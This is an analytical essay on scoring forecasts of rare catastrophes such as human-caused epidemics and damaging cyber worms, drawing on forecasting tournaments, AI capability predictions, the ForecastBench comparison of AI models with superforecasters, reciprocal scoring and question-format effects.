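A year without a large human-caused epidemic is about 1.012 times as likely if the true annual risk is 0.3% as it is if the risk is 1.5% (0.997/0.985). This ratio compounds with each further quiet year, reaching 3, which is modest evidence for the lower figure, after about 91 years and 20 after about 247. Even if the true risk were 1.5%, there would be a 25% chance of 91 quiet years in a row, so the evidence could easily favor the wrong estimate.

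One epidemic would shift the odds fivefold towards the higher figure, offsetting the evidence from about 133 years without one. But it would count only if scientists agreed that people had caused it, and they still disagree about the 1977 influenza.

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. In a year without an epidemic, a forecaster who gave one a 0.3% chance scores better than a forecaster who gave it 1.5%, by about 0.0002. In an epidemic year, the first forecaster scores worse by about 0.024, which takes about 110 quiet years to make up. Until a catastrophe happens, a tournament therefore gives the best score to whoever forecasts the lowest risk, even someone who always says zero.

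A quiet 2028, the year that the epidemic survey asked about, would shift the odds between the two figures by only about 1%.

Worm forecasts are easier to test because the probabilities are higher. The median expert gave a 12% chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 5%. If both meant these as yearly rates, about 14 years without such a worm would be three times as likely under the superforecasters' rate as under the experts' rate.

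### Too low on tests, too high on the laboratory

Participants in the epidemic survey also predicted when AI would reach the capabilities they were asked about. Most thought it would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Williams and colleagues think AI has probably also reached a second capability, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

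Respondents to the worm survey may have made a similar mistake. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's elite-exploit capability by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now judge both dates conservative, because AI became much better at developing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. However, they have not studied Mythos's exploits in depth, and they don't think AI has reached that capability yet, so 2029 could still be right.

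In the Active Site trial, forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much of AI. Parry and colleagues had asked them to predict how many beginners would complete the three core laboratory tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters were almost exactly right about the internet-only group. They predicted that 8% of its 76 members, or about six people, would succeed, and five did. They were less accurate about the AI group, where their forecast implied about 12 successes but there were only four. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, partly because only 17 virologists took part. When Parry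 and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples.

The virologists mostly misjudged how often beginners succeed, with or without AI. Their medians imply that AI raises the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles it. The trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks was a 1.32-fold increase, but the interval was wide and included both forecasts. The virologists may therefore have been closer on AI's effect, which matters most for estimating how much AI adds to the risk.

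The errors about the virology test and the laboratory trial affect the epidemic forecast in opposite directions. AI passed the test early, so the 1.5% forecast applied years sooner than most participants expected. But the trial suggests that 1.5% may be too high, if participants assumed that an AI that could pass the test would also be a good laboratory assistant.

### The 2022 tournament three years later

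The largest check so far tested forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared those answers with the forecasts. The 38 questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, and climate technology.

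The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of findings, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, gives the probabilities participants assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
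| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The misses are correlated, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong about all four. They are still a reason to distrust superforecasters' dates for new AI capabilities.

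Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

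Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events, which did not happen, just as a forecaster who always predicts zero epidemics is usually right.

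The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports the common practice of reporting medians. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. For slow-moving quantities such as losses reported to the FBI, an extended trend therefore deserves at least as much weight as an expert panel, but large human-caused epidemics have no trend to extend.

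### The worm forecasts for 2026

The worm survey's two forecasts for 2026 will soon be due, but strictly speaking nobody can score them, because neither forecast's assumption matches what happened that year. The baseline forecast assumed no further improvement in AI, and the other assumed the elite-exploit capability.

A looser comparison is possible, but it would provide only weak evidence. A year without a $10 billion worm is 1.08 times as likely under the superforecasters' 5% forecast as under the experts' 12%, while a year with one is 2.4 times as likely under the experts' forecast.

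It may also take years to find out whether a worm did $10 billion of damage. NotPetya inspired that threshold, but the main academic study of its cost, published six years after the attack, estimated a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, which is below the threshold.

### Are language models as accurate as superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

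Some of the benchmark's questions come from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and share prices. These suit AI because they mostly require looking up past values. Other questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on these market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison measures improving AI systems against human forecasts collected only once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for correcting for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

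The market questions also call for caution because entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of 11 August, 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters who were no better than the price would seem to beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so both were about as good as the market price, which they could have copied. A forecast of a catastrophe in 2050 has no comparably reliable price to start from.

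The Forecasting Research Institute cites the parity result as a reason to trust AIRO, its dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. But the systems it named as reaching parity were from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, while AIRO launched with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

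In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) tested language models on events that happened after the models' training data ended. Accuracy varied sharply with the type of question and its wording, so the models' good average scores on ForecastBench would be weak evidence of how well they forecast epidemics.

### Does skill carry over to rare events?

The most direct evidence about people comes from the 2022 tournament, where the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Skill may still matter, because accuracy on 38 questions, some of them closely related, is a noisy measure of it, and noise hides correlations. But the results so far give no basis for choosing between the superforecasters' low estimates and the experts' higher ones.

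Similarly, in the Active Site forecasts, the 15 people who best predicted the trial (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) gave a median risk of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. That difference is small next to the disagreement within the group of 15, where the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. The full group's forecasts moved closer together after they learned the trial's result and saw one another's predictions, but this doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate.

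Some weak evidence also points the other way. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that three of the strongest performers in a public forecasting contest put the risk of AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did. Three people are too few to show much, and the reader admits he noticed them partly because he shares their view.

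Skill in ordinary tournaments may not carry over, partly because those tournaments barely penalise errors in small probabilities. A forecaster who says 1% for events that happen 3% of the time worsens their Brier score by only 0.0004 on average, far too little to affect a ranking. The same error would understate the risk of an epidemic by a factor of three. Participants in 2022 who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a person's general habits with small probabilities may matter as much as knowledge of the subject.

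Researchers could test how well forecasters handle small probabilities by asking about many unrelated rare events, instead of waiting many years to observe one kind. If forecasters gave each of 1,000 such events a 0.3% chance, about three should happen. If about 15 happened, the forecasters would have underestimated the chances fivefold. This test could identify forecasters who are careless with small probabilities, but someone who passed it might still know little about terrorists. The institute is working on better ways to forecast low probabilities.

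### How the format changes the answer

Estimates of small probabilities can change greatly with how the question is asked. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

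The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. People may associate percentages with everyday events such as elections and odds with lotteries, or the examples may have suggested much smaller numbers. The lower answer isn't necessarily better, since one in 15 million is below some estimates of the risk of extinction from an asteroid alone.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect could still be large. If a different format lowered the experts' answers only tenfold, their 0.3% forecast for an epidemic would become 0.03%, a bigger change than the fivefold increase they expected from AI. As with the worm survey's dollar totals,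 the ratio between two forecasts in the same format is probably more reliable than either forecast alone.

Format also affects how people read a forecast. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies for chances below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because some readers mistake a larger X for a larger risk. The two epidemic forecasts would be clearer as 3 and 15 in every 1,000 years than as 1 in 333 and 1 in 67.

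### Scoring forecasts without waiting

Reciprocal scoring evaluates forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome is not yet known. Organisers split skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. They can score the predictions as soon as both teams finish, even if the question is about 2050. If each team expects the other to work hard and answer honestly, its best strategy is to look for the true answer, because the other team will probably find it.

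In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods on questions whose answers later became known. Those scored against other forecasters were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try hard on short-term questions, but it can't show that the method works for rare catastrophes.

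Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that teams may agree because they share a misconception. They also warn that the method fails if forecasters find a lazy shortcut to predicting the other team's forecast. For example, if both teams had read a well-known published figure in which experts put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, each could score well by repeating it.

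In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This supports the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting events. But the tournament's results so far show no link between how accurately participants predicted events and how high they estimated the risks to be.

A second remedy is to ask forecasters about early signs of a catastrophe that would be visible within a few years. A useful sign must be reasonably likely to occur and change the estimated risk if it does. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that a nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change the estimated risk of nuclear extinction but is very unlikely, while a deadly naval skirmish is much more likely but would change the estimate little.

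An evidence ratio measures a question's value. The numerator is the difference between forecasters' average estimate of the catastrophe's probability if the answer is yes and their average if it is no. The denominator is the typical spread among forecasters within each case, plus a small constant. In an invented example, forecasters put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.0% on average if a future trial finds a fivefold benefit from AI and 0.4% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points in both cases. The ratio is about 0.6/0.3, or 2. A question whose answer wouldn't change the forecasts, such as who wins a baseball championship, would have a ratio near zero.

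A high ratio shows that forecasters consider a question informative, but they could all be wrong. The virology test gives reason for caution, because a later group still gave a median forecast of 0.3% after AI had passed it. Early signs are most useful when the same people state in advance how each result would change their forecast and then forecast again once they know the result, as most participants did for the Active Site trial.

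### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Righetti estimates the risk of an epidemic with more capable AI at 1.05% a year, with a 90% interval of 0.15% to 12.75%. Readers who remember only the 1.05% will greatly overestimate how much researchers know. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this danger in their own work and describe their results as guides to the order of magnitude.

They reply that explicit estimates are still better than intuition alone. An official who decides not to require DNA screening has acted on some view of the risk, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Two officials might both call an epidemic "unlikely" when one means 0.3% and the other means 10%, without realizing that their estimates differ thirtyfold. Jackson and colleagues add that purely descriptive accounts of catastrophic risk are hard to use for setting limits or choosing between safeguards.

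Unwritten judgements contain the same mistakes as written estimates and are harder to correct, which is a strong argument for writing estimates down. But asking for a number can also introduce a mistake. The people who answered 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another might have said "very unlikely" both times, which would have been a fairer summary of what they knew.

Forecasters also disagree about which dangers are greater, which is a problem for people who suggest using the numbers only to rank dangers. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, though his estimates also include disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from.

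Reporting risk in broad bands is more promising. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that gives a risk level instead of a single probability and records the assumptions behind that level. With tenfold bands, the survey's 0.3% would fall between 0.1% and 1%, and its 1.5% between 1% and 10%. Righetti's interval would span three bands, so a reader could see how uncertain the estimate is.
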